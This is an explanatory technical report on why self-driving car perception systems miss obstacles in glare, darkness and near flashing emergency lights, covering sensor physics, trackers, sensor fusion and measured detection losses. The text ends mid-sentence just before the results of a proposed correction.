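# Self-driving cars that miss obstacles in difficult light, and the evidence needed to approve an updated perception model

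## What does a perception system do, and which lighting is hard for it?

A car's perception system uses sensor data to work out which objects surround the car, where they are and how fast they are moving. Its core is the perception model, software that engineers train on labelled examples rather than write rule by rule. Self-driving cars depend on a perception model, and so do many cars that only help a person to drive. Some of these cars have failed to detect vehicles and people in low sun, in darkness and near flashing lights. Developers usually respond by updating the model, and someone then has to judge whether the update has solved the problem without creating new ones.

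### From light to brakes

Three kinds of sensor supply most of the data. A camera measures the brightness and colour of light from each direction. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure an object's distance and how fast it is approaching. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. All three have gaps even in good conditions. Metal returns a strong radar echo, but wood is almost transparent to radar, according to *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving software. Lidar readings are sparse and often poor on dark or mirror-like surfaces. Not every car has all three sensors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) relies on cameras alone, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls.

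Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car with a forward-facing camera. Light bounces off the pedestrian's clothes, passes through the windscreen and the lens, and lands on an image sensor, which converts it into a grid of numbers. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study of how emergency lights affect object detection, reports that the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 records 36 frames per second, so a new image arrives about every 28 milliseconds.

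The perception model processes each frame and outputs a box around each likely object, with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A low threshold keeps a faint pedestrian but also lets through more shadows and signs that resemble one. Feldman and colleagues filmed a car with red and blue emergency lights on its roof and ran a widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, on the video. The car scored below 0.4 in about 20% of the frames, so a threshold of 0.4 would discard it in those frames. A lower threshold could keep the car, but it would also let through other boxes with similarly low scores.

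A miss, or false negative, is a real obstacle that the perception model does not report in time. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of an obstacle that does not exist, or a report that a camera is blinded when it is not. False alarms can make a car slow down unnecessarily, and Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, part of the Model 3 owner's manual, warns drivers that cruise control may slow down for vehicles or objects that do not exist. The detection rate is the share of the objects present that the model detects. It changes with the threshold, so it is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms at the same threshold.

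The words "in time" in the definition of a miss matter because a car does not normally brake for a single box in a single frame. Separate software, called the tracker, links detections from one frame to the next. It predicts where each known object should appear, compares the predictions with the new boxes, and matches those that overlap. In the standard scheme that *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) describes, a box that matches no prediction starts a new track, which stays unconfirmed until it has lasted a minimum number of frames. This filters out many false alarms but adds some delay.

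The length of the delay depends on the settings. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) presents a research method that confirms a track only after five successful matches and at least half a second. At 36 frames per second, five matches take less than 0.15 seconds, so the half-second minimum determines the delay. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in half a second. The method also deletes an unconfirmed track after 0.2 seconds without a match, so if glare hid our pedestrian for eight frames before confirmation, the process would have to start again. Once confirmed, a track survives gaps of up to half a second. Production cars may well use other values, but under any rule of this kind, the system can respond too late even when the model detects a pedestrian in most frames.

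After confirmation, the tracker passes the pedestrian's position and speed to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. The planner finds that the car's path crosses the pedestrian's and calls for braking, and a controller turns that instruction into brake pressure. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting whose parts run at different speeds. In its drone example, detection and tracking run about 30 times a second and the planner about 10 times. If a car's planner also ran 10 times a second, up to another tenth of a second could pass before the pedestrian affected the plan.

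Some newer designs merge these stages into one model that maps sensor data directly to driving actions. Gammelli and colleagues argue that the functions remain even where the boundaries between them blur, which seems right. But engineers may have no separate list of objects to inspect, so it may be harder to tell where a failure began.

### Who can catch a miss

The consequences of a missed obstacle depend on who is driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, and SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls them automated driving systems. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite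 its name, as TechSpot explains, and the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 and operate without human drivers inside mapped areas.

With driver assistance, if the system misses a pedestrian, the driver may still see them and brake in time to avoid a crash. This relies on the driver paying attention and, in bad light, seeing better than the camera, even though both may be facing the same low sun. Many cars therefore add degradation detection, which is software that checks whether the sensor data is still good enough and warns the driver or slows the car if it is not.

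An automated driving system has no such backup. At Level 4 there may be nobody in the driver's seat. At Level 3 the system can ask a person to take over, but that person need not watch the road until asked, so the developer cannot count on anyone noticing a missed obstacle as it happens. The system must detect the obstacle itself, or recognise that it cannot see and slow down or stop.

Developers can also limit where and when a system drives. Its operating conditions, which the industry calls its operational design domain, are the roads, weather and light it is designed for. A robotaxi company might exclude thick fog, for example, and keep its cars parked until the fog lifts. Driver assistance systems often leave more to the driver. Tesla warns in its manual that its features may not work as intended on poorly lit roads at night, in tunnels, or when headlights or direct sunlight interfere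 with the cameras, and it tells drivers to stay alert and in control.

### Five kinds of hard lighting

Five kinds of lighting cause trouble: low sun, darkness, sudden change, flashing or flickering lamps, and reflections. Hyundai's *Sensor Limitations*, a page of its owner's manual, lists all of these except flashing or flickering lamps among the conditions in which the front camera may perform worse.

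Low sun can shine into the lens and wash out part of the image, or sit just behind an obstacle such as a pedestrian, leaving a dark shape against a bright sky. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of methods and datasets for automated driving, classes both low sun and strong backlighting as glare.

At night, most of the picture gets too little light, and a few spots often get too much. Lamps in a night scene can be 100,000 times brighter than the dark areas near them, according to *ISETHDR* (2024), a study that simulates driving images from the physics of light. Most image sensors cannot record that range in one exposure. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image, and the camera needs a wide one to capture a pedestrian beside an oncoming headlight. Away from the lamps, a small pixel may collect only a few dozen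 photons per frame, so random noise hides faint differences between a dark coat and a dark road.

Sudden changes in light occur mainly at tunnel entrances and exits. A camera adjusts its exposure to the scene, and a simple controller sets the exposure from the brightness of the previous frame. *JOCA* (2025), a study of camera design, simulated abrupt switches between day and night and found that such a controller often produced saturated images, in which bright areas turn pure white, when the scene went from dark to bright. When the scene went from bright to dark, the results were no worse than in constant darkness. If the simulation is a fair guide, leaving a tunnel by day is harder for such a camera than entering one.

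Flashing and flickering lamps cause separate problems. The flashing lights of police cars, ambulances and fire engines throw rhythmic flare across the image. Feldman and colleagues tested publicly available detectors on video from a Tesla's front camera, since they had no access to Tesla's own detectors. Scores for a car stayed above 0.9 with its emergency lights off, but at times dipped below 0.4 with them on. Flicker occurs because many LED lamps switch on and off faster than the eye can follow. A short exposure may fall in the off phase, so that a lit traffic signal or brake lamp looks dark. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that many automotive image sensors already correct for this. The correction makes the lamp itself look right but does not remove flare that covers the objects around it.

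Reflections mostly come from wet roads. Puddles reflect sunlight, streetlights and the lights of oncoming vehicles, according to Hyundai. Roads can be wet when it isn't raining, so *All You Need for Object Detection* records wet roads separately from rain when it compares datasets.

These kinds of difficult light overlap on real roads. An ambulance at a crash scene on a wet night combines darkness, flashing lamps and reflections, and testing each one separately may provide little evidence of how the system handles them together.

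### Fog, smoke and dust

Investigators and researchers often group fog, smoke and dust with glare and darkness, even though the first three are not lighting conditions. They do so mainly because all of these affect a camera image in similar ways: contrast drops, and the outline of an obstacle fades into its background. In each case, a degradation detection system must also determine whether the road is still visible to the camera. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a test of how AI models understand driving scenes in bad conditions, groups low light with fog, rain and snow. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists low light, direct sun, fog, rain and snow as forms of low visibility that can significantly degrade performance.

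A sensor that lets a car detect obstacles at night may do little in fog, and a single figure for "low visibility" that covers both conditions can hide this difference. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but fog scatters its pulses and makes its readings sparse and unstable. Radar works better in fog but gives only a coarse outline of objects.

### What NHTSA means by reduced visibility

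The most useful official definition of reduced visibility comes from an NHTSA investigation of crashes involving Tesla's FSD. In a letter to Tesla of July 2, 2026, NHTSA (2026) defined reduced visibility conditions as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote on this phrase, wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light that shines into the camera.

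The definition covers only the reduced visibility that remains after the car has used its own remedies, such as headlights and exposure control. An ordinary night with working headlights may fall outside it, and so may some glare. The definition sets no fixed limit in lux or in metres of visibility. It seems to follow that the same evening sun could count as reduced visibility for one car but not for another with better exposure control, and that a condition could stop counting after a successful software update. The five kinds of hard lighting are a wider category, since they include darkness that headlights only partly relieve.

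In the same letter, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" during vehicle operation, repeating the words of its first letter to Tesla on the subject (NHTSA, 2024). These conditions are hard for the system but not rare, though people who write about these failures often call the lighting unusual. Anyone who commutes westward in the evening may face low sun for weeks, so a weakness that appears only in glare can still affect many trips.

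### Updates and safety cases

Many manufacturers now deliver software changes by over-the-air update, which means they send new software to the car wirelessly, without a workshop visit. A manufacturer can change the perception model in a whole fleet this way, so an error in the new version can also reach the whole fleet. The previous model is the version in use before the update, and the updated model is the version that replaces it. A regression is a case that the previous model handled and the updated model does not, such as a cyclist in plain daylight whom the car no longer detects after the model was trained on night scenes.

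A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are central to new United Nations rules for automated driving systems, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which was written while the rules were still a draft. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Under the rules, a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and according to UN News (2026), the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. The stated use includes the operating conditions, so an argument based on daytime city driving does not cover driving on a motorway at night.

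## How does difficult light hide an obstacle from the sensors and the model?

Difficult light can hide an obstacle from a self-driving car at several stages. Stray light in the lens can obscure it, the image sensor can saturate or record mostly noise, and the perception model can score it too low to count as a detection. A software update can correct some of these failures, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

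### How a camera turns light into numbers

Luminance describes how bright a surface looks, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). A camera's lens focuses light from each small patch of the scene onto one pixel. During the exposure, photons release electrons in the pixel, which stores them. A circuit then reads the stored charge as a voltage and converts it to a number.

A pixel can hold only so many electrons. Once it is full, it is saturated: brighter light produces the same number, and surplus charge may spill into neighbouring pixels and enlarge the white patch. At the dark end, the limit is noise. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Even a perfect sensor has this shot noise, because it comes from the nature of light, as *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications*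 (2020) explains. The readout circuit adds electrical noise of its own, called read noise. If r is the read noise in electrons and N the number of electrons collected, then

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)

When a pixel collects 10,000 electrons, shot noise is about 100 electrons, or 1% of the signal. When it collects only 25, shot noise is 5 electrons, or 20%, before read noise is added. A longer exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio by collecting more light, but it also brings bright areas closer to saturation and blurs anything that moves.

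### A pedestrian beside the low sun

Engineers usually give dynamic range in decibels (dB):

dynamic range = 20 log₁₀ (brightest luminance / darkest luminance)

Each tenfold increase in the luminance ratio adds 20 dB, and each doubling adds about 6 dB. Suppose a pedestrian stands in shade, close to the sun in the camera's view. The sun's disc has a luminance of about 1.6 billion cd/m² at noon, and the pedestrian's clothes have about 1,000 cd/m². The ratio is about 1.6 million, or 124 dB (20 log₁₀ 1,600,000).

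Both inputs are rough estimates. Mobley's *Luminosity Functions* lists clear blue sky at 3,000 cd/m², so clothing that reflects a third of that skylight would have a luminance of about 1,000 cd/m². A black coat might be ten times darker, which would raise the figure to 144 dB. The sun is dimmer near the horizon than at noon because its light passes through more air, and a sun ten times dimmer would lower either result by 20 dB.

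Current sensors can cover much of this range. In *Automotive CMOS Image Sensor Family with 2.1µm LFM Pixel*, Innocent, Velichko and colleagues describe a sensor from the chipmaker onsemi that reaches 110 dB in one exposure of about 10 milliseconds. A second exposure, 100 times shorter, adds 40 dB and captures the sun and its mirror-like reflections. Mitra (2026) reports in *HDR image sensors integrate with autonomous platforms* that a sensor from Omnivision reaches up to 140 dB in a single exposure.

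The sensor's 110 dB range falls 14 dB short of the scene's 124 dB, so the sun is about five times too bright for it. This shortfall does little harm if the exposure suits the pedestrian, because only the sun's disc saturates and a car does not need detail inside the disc. A controller that shortens the exposure to protect the bright sky does more harm, because the pedestrian's signal then falls towards the noise level. The bottom of a sensor's quoted range is normally the level at which signal and noise are equal, so the image of an object at that level is barely usable.

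Software then uses tone mapping to compress the recorded values into a smaller range. The onsemi sensor itself compresses 26-bit values (about 67 million levels) to 16 bits (about 65,000). If later processing spread 150 dB evenly over the 256 levels of an ordinary photograph, each step would be a brightness change of about 7%. A pedestrian 5% darker than the wall behind could then get the same value as the wall. Real tone mapping adapts to the scene and usually does better, but with a fixed number of levels, keeping some contrasts means losing others.

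### Why flare can hide the pedestrian anyway

Some of the sunlight that enters a lens scatters off dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture, or reflects between glass surfaces, and lands on the wrong pixels. This stray light is called flare, and the diffuse part that covers the whole image is called veiling glare.

Talvala, Adams and colleagues measured veiling glare by photographing a small white LED with three digital cameras (*Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging*). In the best of the three, a Canon stills camera, the uniform glow across the frame was about a million times dimmer than the LED. At the same ratio, the sun would produce a glow of about 1,500 cd/m², brighter than the pedestrian. The sun also covers many pixels, each of which adds its own glow, so the real glow could be much brighter.

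The veil of scattered light adds the same amount of brightness to the obstacle and to its background. If the pedestrian is at 1,000 cd/m² and the wall behind is at 2,000, the wall is twice as bright. With a veil of 1,500, the values become 2,500 and 3,500, and the wall is only 40% brighter. With a veil of 15,000, the difference shrinks to about 6%. The pedestrian may then be almost invisible, even if both values are well within the sensor's range.

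A large bright area reduces the range of light a camera can record more than a small one does. Using simulation, Talvala and colleagues estimated that the Canon could record nearly 20 stops with only a point of light in view, but 9 stops when a bright source filled half the frame. A stop is a doubling of light, so the range fell from about 120 dB to 54 dB. A bright evening sky over a dark street might have a similar effect. Taking several exposures does not help, because, as McCann Imaging's *Camera Veiling Glare* explains, it does not change the range of light that falls on the sensor. Koren (2018) notes in *Measuring the impact of flare light on dynamic range* that newer sensors may reach 120 dB or more on their own, but a complete camera rarely comes close. The range on a sensor's data sheet is therefore weak evidence of what a car's camera can record when it faces the sun.

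Software can partly correct for glare by subtracting an estimate of it. Talvala and colleagues give the example of a pixel where glare is 15 times stronger than the true signal. An 8-bit sensor then has only about four bits, or 16 levels, left for the scene. The shot noise from the glare also remains after the subtraction. Where flare has saturated the pixels, subtraction cannot recover the scene.

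A sensor with a wider dynamic range helps with saturation. *ISETHDR* simulated a sensor whose pixels each contain a large light detector and a small one with a hundredth of the sensitivity. In a night scene, headlights behind a motorcyclist saturated much of the image from the large detectors. The small detectors preserved contrast in parts of that area, and the rider was easier to see in the combined image.

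### Darkness, blur and noise

At night, most of the camera's pixels collect too few photons. If a patch of road gives 36 photons per pixel and a dark coat gives 30, the difference of 6 is no larger than the shot noise in a single pixel, so comparing one pixel with its neighbour reveals almost nothing.

A detector can still find the coat by combining many pixels, since averaging n pixels cuts the noise by a factor of √n. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the noise from 6 to 0.6, and the coat stands out. But a pedestrian twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels, which doubles the averaged noise, so noise shortens the distance at which a camera can detect someone. Newer cameras with more pixels don't necessarily fix this, because their pixels tend to be smaller, and TechInsights' *Automotive Image Sensors Walk the Tight Rope* (2026) reports that the pressure to shrink pixels reduces native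 low-light performance.

A longer exposure can make a dark scene clearer, but it also increases flare and motion blur. *ISETHDR* compared phone photographs of a night scene, taken with exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds, with simulated versions. Two riders with headlights behind them at first became clearer as the exposure increased, but at the longest exposure, flare covered much of both riders. Motion blur is also a problem when the car turns. A car turning a corner at 30 degrees per second rotates 0.9 degrees during a 30-millisecond exposure. At a distance of 30 metres, that smears the image by nearly half a metre, about the width of a pedestrian.

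### Can a car stop within its headlights?

On an unlit road, the headlights decide how far ahead there is much light to collect. A car needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

to stop, where v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 60 mph (97 km/h), v is 88 feet per second.

US road designers assume a delay of 2.5 seconds before braking and a gentle deceleration of 11.2 ft/s². *Stopping Sight Distance*, from the Texas transport department's (TxDOT) design manual, gives the resulting distances. *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) guide, uses 1.1 seconds and 17.7 ft/s² for an average driver. It also says that most cars can brake at 0.7 g or more in an emergency, and at 0.4 g or more on wet pavement. The last two rows below combine these two braking rates with a delay of half a second, the minimum the highway tracker in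 the previous section needs to confirm an object.

| Case at 60 mph | Before braking | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-design standard | 220 ft | 346 ft | 566 ft (173 m) |
| Average driver | 97 ft | 219 ft | 315 ft (96 m) |
| Automatic braking, dry road | 44 ft | 172 ft | 216 ft (66 m) |
| Automatic braking, wet road | 44 ft | 301 ft | 345 ft (105 m) |

Low beams often do not reach that far. IIHS (2021), a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, found that they lit between 125 and 460 feet of road, and just over 200 feet on average. Even with automatic braking on a dry road, a car traveling at 60 mph needs slightly more than that average distance to stop. At the same speed, it would cover the 125 feet lit by the weakest lamps in 1.4 seconds.

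AAA's *Test Results* (2015), from the American motoring association, gives longer distances: 300 feet for basic halogen lamps and 450 feet for LEDs. AAA assessed how far away a person could perceive a non-reflective object, while IIHS measures how far the light stays above 5 lux at 10 inches from the ground, according to IIHS's *Headlights*. A camera's detection range may differ from both distances, because the camera may detect a pedestrian in weaker light or miss one in stronger light. Both distances leave little room for stopping, so a car whose driver assistance system detects a dark-clothed pedestrian only at the edge of the low beams may still hit them. The highest suitable speed on low beams was between 39 and 52 mph, based on AAA's distances and the cautious road-design assumptions.

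### Flickering lamps and tunnel exits

An LED lamp that pulses 90 times a second has a cycle of about 11 milliseconds. If the lamp is lit for a fifth of each cycle, a 1-millisecond exposure, which a camera might use in bright sun, misses the pulse completely in about 70% of frames, and the lamp looks dark in those frames.

An exposure longer than the dark part of a pulsed LED's cycle always catches some light. eeNews Europe's *CMOS automotive camera with LED flicker mitigation and HDR imaging* describes a Sony-based sensor that uses such an exposure for lamps that pulse more than 90 times per second. In daylight, though, a long exposure can saturate ordinary pixels. Innocent and colleagues give each pixel an overflow store so that it can hold 600,000 electrons. Their 10-millisecond exposure can then capture almost all pulsed automotive LEDs without saturating, but it causes some motion blur.

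Flicker also limits how well a camera can widen its dynamic range by combining several exposures. If a lamp is lit during the long exposure and dark during the short one, it appears lit in only one of the two images. Moving objects cause similar errors because they are in slightly different places in each image.

When a car leaves a tunnel by day, a camera with a narrow dynamic range has to readjust its exposure, and the model can miss an obstacle in any badly exposed frame. Innocent and colleagues expect that a camera with a dynamic range of 150 dB can keep its exposure time fixed in most practical situations. This would remove the delay from readjustment, but sunlight from the tunnel opening can still cause flare.

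### What lidar and radar lose

Sunlight contains the same infrared wavelengths as a lidar's laser, so the detector has to pick out a weak returning pulse from a fluctuating background. Guo (2025) calculates the effect on range in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*. The echo from a surface weakens with the square of its distance. Reflected sunlight hardly changes with distance, because the patch in the detector's view grows as fast as the light from each part of it weakens. Guo sets the trigger level at five times the background noise, so that noise alone crosses it fewer than three times in ten million comparisons. The maximum range is the distance at which the echo's peak drops to that level. If sunlight doubles the noise, the maximum range falls by about 30% (a factor of √2), ignoring absorption by the air.

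Nearby objects return a stronger lidar signal than the sensor needs to detect them, so sunlight can weaken the signal without removing many points. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* reports a test in which a lamp simulated desert sunlight of 80,000 lux. The average return strength fell by 47%, but the number of points on the target, which was fixed to the lamp unit, fell by only 1.6%. Distant or dark obstacles would probably lose more points.

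Direct sun can also create false alarms. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* compared three lidars outdoors. General daylight did not measurably change the strength of their returns, but when the rising sun shone straight into them, two of the three reported points in empty air, at distances across their whole range. In one measurement, 90% of these points lay within three degrees of the sun's centre. Sunlight reflected from a parked car had a similar effect. The third lidar showed neither problem, although it used the same sensing principle and a similar wavelength, so signal processing seems to matter a great deal. Frequency-modulated lidar, a different type, compares the frequency of the returning light with that of the outgoing beam, and Guo reports that background light does not affect it.

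Radar works equally well in sun and darkness, but it has trouble with stationary objects. It measures how fast each echo approaches, which helps distinguish moving vehicles from the road. Once the car's own motion is corrected for, a stopped vehicle has the same zero speed as the road surface, a guard rail or a bridge, so it does not stand out. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) leaves stationary detections out of its analysis because it is impossible to tell whether they come from ground reflections. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites test data from comma.ai, a maker of driver assistance software, in which overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic braking events.

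| Sensor | Low sun | Darkness | Weakness in any light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Flare, saturation | Noise, blur, limited headlight reach | Measures distance only indirectly |
| Pulsed lidar | Shorter range; false points on some models | Little or no loss | Sparse points on distant objects |
| Radar | No loss | No loss | Stationary obstacles resemble clutter |

### How the model loses a faint obstacle

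A perception model can miss a pedestrian whom a person could find in the same image. The model learns from its training images which patterns usually go with a pedestrian. Its accuracy often falls when the images in use differ statistically from those in training, a difference engineers call distribution shift. Low sun turns a pedestrian into a silhouette without colour or texture. Flare weakens edges, and noise adds grain that resembles fine detail. A model trained mainly on images taken in clear daylight may have learned to rely on features that are missing in difficult light.

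According to *ISETHDR*, real night scenes are so difficult to measure and label that several research groups have produced synthetic ones. People who label dark frames may also overlook a faint pedestrian, which teaches the model to treat that pattern as background. Training images from one camera may not suit another. *ELVIS* (2025), a study of recognising objects in dark video, describes faint horizontal or vertical bands that vary from camera to camera, and notes that each camera's image processor introduces its own errors. A change of camera or tone mapping can therefore cause a distribution shift even if the roads and the light stay the same.

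Distribution shift often lowers the model's confidence scores. If a pedestrian's score drops below the threshold, the model leaves the pedestrian off its list of objects, and the next stage receives the same output as it would for an empty road. Without degradation detection, the list doesn't show whether there is no pedestrian or that part of the image is unreadable.

The tracker can turn partial detection into a complete miss. The highway tracker described earlier confirms a track after at least half a second and deletes an unconfirmed one after 0.2 seconds without a match. A flashing light might leave a pedestrian detectable for 0.25 seconds, hide them for the next 0.25 seconds, and repeat. The model would then detect the pedestrian in half of the frames, but the tracker would never confirm them because it would delete each new track about 0.45 seconds after the first detection. If the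 model missed the same share of frames at random, any given frame would be followed by eight misses in a row, enough to delete a track at 36 frames per second, only about once in 250 times. A detection rate averaged over frames does not show this difference, so the length of the gaps matters as much as their number when interpreting measurements of how much detection falls in glare and darkness.

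### Combining sensors

Most of these weaknesses do not overlap, which is the main argument for using several kinds of sensor. If a camera missed 10% of obstacles, a lidar 5% and a radar 20%, and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same obstacle only once in 1,000 cases. In practice the misses are not fully independent. Low sun can flood the camera and disturb the lidar in the same direction, leaving only the radar, which is least reliable when the obstacle is stationary.

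Sensor fusion, the software that combines the sensors' reports, also needs a rule for when they disagree. If one report is enough to trigger braking, the car may brake for bridges and for false lidar points near the sun. If two sensors must agree, the car won't brake for an obstacle that only one of them detects.

A more flexible method weighs each report by its reliability, but this can fail, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that in good light the camera misses 2% of obstacles and correctly reports nothing on 98% of clear roads. An empty camera report is then 49 times as likely on a clear road as on a blocked one. Suppose also that a radar echo from a stationary object is 10 times as likely when there is a real obstacle. If the radar returns an echo and the camera reports nothing, the odds of an obstacle fall to about a fifth of what they were (10 divided by 49),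 so the software discounts the radar report even if it is correct.

In glare, the camera might miss half of all obstacles. An empty camera report is then only about twice as likely on a clear road as on a blocked one, and the same radar echo raises the odds of an obstacle about fivefold. The fusion software can give the camera's report less weight only if it has a good estimate of how well the camera is working at that moment. If degradation detection misses the glare, the software keeps the weight that suits good light, and the blinded camera's empty report can lead it to reject an obstacle the radar has detected.

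## How much detection is lost in glare and darkness when it is measured?

Measured losses in the dark range from almost nothing to a complete failure to brake, depending on the sensors, the car model and the pedestrian's clothes. Researchers measure them mainly by running perception models on labelled images or by driving production cars towards dummies on a test track. Several of these tests, including those in the new US braking standard, do not cover low sun.

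### Comparing day with night

A fair comparison of day and night needs two sets of images that differ only in their light, and such sets are hard to collect. *ACDC* (2021) introduced a dataset of driving images in fog, night, rain and snow. When *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) evaluated object detectors on it, the detectors scored higher in some bad conditions than in clear weather. The clear images had the largest share of small objects, which are harder to detect, while scenes in bad weather often had fewer, larger objects. The difference between two such scores therefore depends on the objects in the images as well as the light.

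*Sun Off, Lights On* (2024) explains that ACDC partly solves this problem with daytime images taken at the same places with the same camera. People and vehicles will still have moved between visits. The set is also small, with 506 night images for training and validation and another 500 for testing.

BDD100K, a larger dataset of American driving, has far more night images, but the count depends on how night is defined. *Cooperative Students* (2024) used 32,998 of them for training and 4,707 for testing. Feldman and colleagues counted only images whose average brightness fell below a fixed threshold, and found about 27,500. This rule may leave out well-lit city streets, which are probably the easier night scenes.

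For nuScenes, another widely used dataset, *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) reports 587 night frames in the validation set, against 5,282 by day. A single score for the whole set can therefore hide a serious weakness at night. A model that detected 90% of objects by day and 50% at night would average about 86%. The small night sample also makes rankings unstable. The paper's method, which estimates distance from radar and camera data, changed rank at night when training started from different random numbers.

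Some published night scores come from images altered to look dark. *UniDA3D* (2026) altered nuScenes images to simulate night, haze and rain, and evaluated its method on the altered versions. Artificial darkness may leave out the flare and sensor noise of a real street, so a good score on it is weaker evidence than a good score on real night images.

### What lidar adds at night

In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) compared three detectors on recordings from a German motorway work zone. They drove the route by day and by night, about a week apart. Their main metric, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 1. It rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises more false alarms, across all confidence thresholds. A detection counts only if it places the object close enough to its true position.

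| Detector | Sensors | Day mAP | Night mAP | Night mAP with extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | Cameras | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The three detectors can be compared within each column, but the day and night columns cannot be compared directly because the night scores leave out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians. The night recordings contain only two pedestrians, so they provide no useful evidence about detecting people in the dark.

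At night, the camera detector scored less than half as high as the lidar detector. The gap was 0.45 at night and 0.39 by day, so darkness probably explains little of it. Cameras measure distance only indirectly, and the camera detector misplaced the objects it found by an average of 0.87 metres both by day and at night, compared with 0.14 metres for the lidar detector at night.

The extra training data from a general driving dataset and simulated work zones improved all three detectors, but the camera detector still scored only about half as high as lidar alone. Adding cameras to lidar raised the night score by 0.02 at most, and could also lower it. When Xie and colleagues trained the detectors only on the general dataset, lidar alone scored 0.45 in the work zone at night and the combination scored 0.24. A second sensor therefore helps only if the model has learned to use it in similar conditions.

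*TriLICT* (2026) isolates the effect of darkness better, because its metric does not depend on distance. It compares networks that label every pixel in an image, for example as road, car or person. It scores them by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels shared by the prediction and the correct label, divided by the number covered by either. Every camera-only network did much worse at night, most of all on pedestrians. The best of them scored 49.0% on pedestrians at night, compared with 70.4% for an earlier method that combines a camera with lidar and 74.3% for the paper's own combined method.

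At night, the camera-only networks differed by up to 8.9 percentage points across all classes, and the new method beat the best of them by 17.8 points. The paper concludes that a better camera-only network cannot make up for the visual information missing at night. This fits the physics of dark images, but a camera that collected more light might narrow the gap.

These scores do not measure how long each gap in detection lasts, so they are not crash rates. Xie and colleagues also tested two models that plan the car's path from camera and lidar data. For one of them, VAD, the average error in the predicted path was about 50% larger at night than by day (0.94 metres against 0.62), but the share of frames in which the planned path hit an obstacle rose only from 1.87% to 2.16%. Both results come from recorded drives, in which other road users cannot react to the plan.

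### Flashing emergency lights

Datasets that separate only day from night cannot show the effect of glare, and ACDC has no category for low sun. *SARFusion* (2026) tests detectors that combine cameras with lidar in strong sunlight, snow, rain and fog. It treats sunlight mainly as a camera problem, whereas the other three conditions can disturb both sensors.

Feldman and colleagues had to make their own recordings to study glare from emergency lights. They used the Tesla camera and six other driver assistance cameras, one from an unnamed manufacturer and five sold online. They ran four detectors on footage of a car with its emergency lights off and then on. The lights made the detectors' scores for the car unstable with every camera. In one pair of frames from the Tesla, a detector called SSD scored the car 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

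A light sensor in the laboratory measured a blue lamp pulsing about 1.3 times a second, and the scores of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate. This is strong evidence that the lamp caused the swings. Each cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, so if flare hid the car for half of each cycle, every gap would last about 0.38 seconds. That is nearly twice as long as the highway tracker described earlier keeps an unconfirmed track. Feldman and colleagues also added three common trackers to one of the detectors, and none compensated for the missed detections.

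The loss varied with the lights used. Faster R-CNN's low scores in a fifth of frames, described earlier, occurred with red and blue lights. With blue lights alone, its score stayed above 0.9 in 90% of frames. Colour may not be the reason for the difference, since the two sets of lights were different products.

In another experiment, the researchers filmed a car from five metres away as daylight faded. With the emergency lights off, the scores stayed high even in darkness. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. So in this test, the loss came from the combination of darkness and flashing lights. But five metres is very close, and darkness alone might matter more at the distance where braking has to begin.

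### How well did the proposed correction work?

Feldman and colleagues propose a correction called Caracetamol, which runs two detectors on every frame and combines their detections. The original detector receives the unaltered image. The second is a copy retrained on driving images, with artificial flashes added to the night scenes. It receives an image from which another network has tried to remove the flare.

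The researchers tested it on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles:

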